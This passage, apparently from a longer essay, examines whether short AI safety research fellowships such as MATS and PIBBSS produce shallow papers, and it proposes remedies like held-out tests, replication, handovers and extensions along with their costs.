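A programme that wants results in three months will tend to attract topics that can provide them. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a programme in agent foundations, a mainly theoretical field that studies what goal-directed systems have in common. The organiser writes that in an experimental project, a fellow can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the results within three months, which often gives a coherent paper even if the results are a surprise. Useful progress in agent foundations seems to take longer. The fellowship had produced no papers because, in the organiser's view, it had no results yet, though the organiser also partly blamed their own skill at finding suitable projects.

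More experienced fellows may need less time. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety, ran a three-month fellowship in London in 2024, mainly for people with a doctorate or close to one. Magdalena Wache completed a mathematical framework for describing cause and effect at different levels of detail. Another fellow, the Toronto mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, extended results in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some safety researchers use to study how models learn. PIBBSS itself says that its fellows were more senior than in 2023 and that their work was more complete as a result, but some of the other theoretical projects were still preliminary.

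MATS has faced more direct criticism. In late 2025 one of the people who run it posted *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay arguing that the field should grow faster. A commenter replied that the typical fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. The commenter said fellows might be better at machine learning than before, but by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

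The essay's author called the claim about half the fellows incorrect, based on personal experience, and pointed to a much lower acceptance rate and to rising technical ability, as measured by coding scores, mentors' ratings and the jobs fellows get. The author argued that the critic had instead noticed a shift among mentors from theory to experiments. Fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy than they did three years earlier, which the author considers good. MATS has offered strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows took part.

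The critic wasn't persuaded. The acceptance rate would also fall if a prestigious programme attracted more people who were good at getting into programmes. And ratings may have risen because more mentors now want technical skill and little else.

Neither side proved its case, and nobody had surveyed the fellows on why AI might be dangerous. The reply about rising ability is weaker than it sounds, since coding scores barely predict mentors' ratings, and those ratings have stayed flat in recent cohorts. But both sides agree that MATS has moved towards experiments, and mostly disagree about whether that is bad. MATS could settle the factual question by asking every fellow to write half a page on why AI might be dangerous in the last week of the programme, and having outsiders read the answers without names.

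A MATS mentor in the same discussion was more worried about the research. At a recent poster session, the mentor found most of the projects fairly shallow. The mentor wrote that nobody can expect deep science in three months, but that few projects even seemed to be heading that way. The mentor attributed this to career incentives, since fellows gain most from work that employers can quickly recognise, even if the mentor would prefer them to think. For the next cohort, the mentor had therefore chosen people who would be happy to spend the whole phase thinking without much to show for it. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship that way, writing a few blog posts, and believed it led to deeper thinking later.

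This criticism resembles the earlier objection to Ethan Perez's habit of starting from whatever is quick to test, but it applies to the whole programme. An individual mentor can choose to reward thinking, but three months of thought is hard to show on a CV, and the fellow still has to apply for jobs afterwards.

### Papers as the reward

Once a paper is out, a fellow usually gains more from starting a second project than from testing the first one again. In MATS's survey of 72 alumni, one person planned to begin with quick projects that connected to other people's work. They didn't want to publish something, "get some LW [LessWrong] upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". Other alumni did continue their work after the programme. One was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project at Imperial College London, and another was pursuing research from the programme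 in graduate school at Oxford. One had kept up a research conversation with their mentor for almost two years. The survey doesn't show how common this is.

Working quickly also affects what fellows learn. One respondent thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder and the work was less hurried.

The survey's only figure on quality is that 8% of respondents said MATS had made their publication's quality "much higher". That is about six people if it refers to everyone who replied, or four if it refers to those who had published. Some of the other 92% may have seen a smaller improvement. On a similar question about other achievements, alumni could also answer "somewhat higher", and MATS doesn't report how many chose that for their publications. Many also thought their paper might not have existed without the programme,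 so they had no other version to compare it with. Respondents were judging their own work, so the figure can't show whether the papers were deep.

Requiring papers has benefits too. A fellow who submits to a conference at least gets comments from reviewers who don't know the mentor and may not share the field's assumptions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which covers AI, describes a field with its own training, funding and ways of publishing, all of which a young researcher can use without dealing with outsiders. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect extremely capable AI within two years may feel there's no time to write papers. The Dovetail organiser thinks the field is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues.

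Programmes could keep that benefit and reduce the pressure by also rewarding other kinds of work. An extension committee could give as much credit for finding a serious error in an earlier fellow's paper as for a new result. This would require almost no extra resources, but employers would also have to value such work.

### No comparison group

It is hard to tell from what the programmes publish whether short fellowships produce shallow papers, as critics say, or good ones, as the programmes say. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published results for any comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

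Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission. She would count how many in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, and how many have published. Since cohorts are small, several programmes would have to pool their records.

Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, said that the programme mainly tries to speed up careers and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He added that a major funder, Coefficient Giving, had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. When another commenter proposed choosing some fellows by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want the best people, and that a weaker cohort could do real harm if very powerful AI is only a few years away. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal, which,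 as she replied, uses old records and wouldn't change who gets in.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that a comparison at the cut-off would leave out the best participants. In that person's experience, the top three often have more impact than the rest of a cohort combined. The same is probably true of papers, since one result that others build on for years can be worth more than ten that nobody uses. A comparison at the cut-off could still help a programme decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60.

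Finding out whether fellows' papers are shallower than papers from longer projects would take a comparison of the papers themselves, because even a perfect study of careers wouldn't show it. Someone could match 50 fellowship papers with 50 papers from doctoral students or research teams on the same topics in the same year. Reviewers would apply the six checks above without being told which were which. They might still recognise some of the papers, and their authors would differ in experience as well as time. With two reviewers each spending two hours per paper, the reviewing would take 400 hours, less than one fellow's main phase.

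### What more depth costs in time

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a 12-week main phase.

| Remedy | Delay to the first public result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test of the main result | A few days to a week | Some exciting results disappear |
| Permission to end with a negative result | None, and it may save weeks | Employers may value it less |
| Replication as a first task | Two weeks | Less time for the fellow's own idea |
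| Handing the project to a successor | A few days, to prepare notes and code | The successor needs weeks to catch up |
| Extension | Up to 6 to 12 months if the paper waits for it | Money that could support other fellows |
| Longer affiliate post | Possibly a year or more | Few people can have one |

Every project with an experimental result should include a fresh test of that result on data set aside for the purpose. The test takes little time, and the fellow can set the data aside in the first week. Programmes could ask fellows to present a single slide at the closing symposium showing how many ideas they tried and whether the chosen one worked again.

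Fellows will find it easier to fill in that slide honestly if they are allowed to end with a negative result. If they believe that MATS counts only successes when it reviews their work for the extension, they have a reason to keep trying variations until something works, which is how the 40% arises. A programme can remove much of that pressure by announcing in week one that a well-tested failure can earn an extension, perhaps on a new project.

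One failed test can be quite informative. If 10% of ideas are true and the test detects 80% of the true ones, an idea that fails has only about a 2% chance of being true:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

This assumes that the code works and the test is sensitive enough, so a fellow should first show that the set-up can detect a known effect.

Replication gives newcomers a project with a clear method and a known answer to compare theirs with. If a cohort of 100 fellows spent its first two weeks in pairs, with each pair repeating the main experiment of an earlier fellowship paper, it would produce 50 replications. This would take 200 of the cohort's 1,200 fellow-weeks, or a sixth of the main phase. That's a lot, and experienced fellows may learn little from replicating. A programme could start with the ten papers that other researchers rely on most. Twenty fellows could replicate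 these in two weeks, using 40 fellow-weeks in total.

Handing over a project lets the first fellow publish on time while a second fellow adds the missing tests. The second fellow also has less reason to defend the original result. But they won't know about the failed attempts and odd settings that never reached the paper, and could easily spend three of their 12 weeks finding out about them. Good notes and a few calls would shorten this time. The two fellows should also agree on authorship before the second one starts, because few people will want to spend three months improving a paper that mostly benefits someone else's career.

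An extension avoids the handover, since the person who knows the project best keeps working on it. At MATS's current rate of $7,680 a month, six months of living costs come to $46,080 before compute, slightly more than the $43,200 in stipend and compute for a new fellow in the winter 2027 main phase. A programme with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between giving one project more depth and starting another. An extension makes sense when a project's main result has survived a fresh test and would matter if it held more widely. The fellow can post a preprint first so the extra months don't delay the first public result.

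Some questions need more than a year, or have no natural first paper. In January 2024 PIBBSS started an affiliate programme to support sustained research alongside its summer fellowship. Its public report on 2024 gives no results for the affiliates, so we cannot yet tell whether they did deeper work. Affiliate positions seem most useful in theoretical fields like agent foundations, where 12 weeks may not be enough to tell whether an idea is good. They also carry the most risk, because a researcher without a deadline can spend a year on an idea that a mentor would have quickly rejected. A review every three months would catch some of these cases, provided affiliates can pass it by explaining what they have ruled out.
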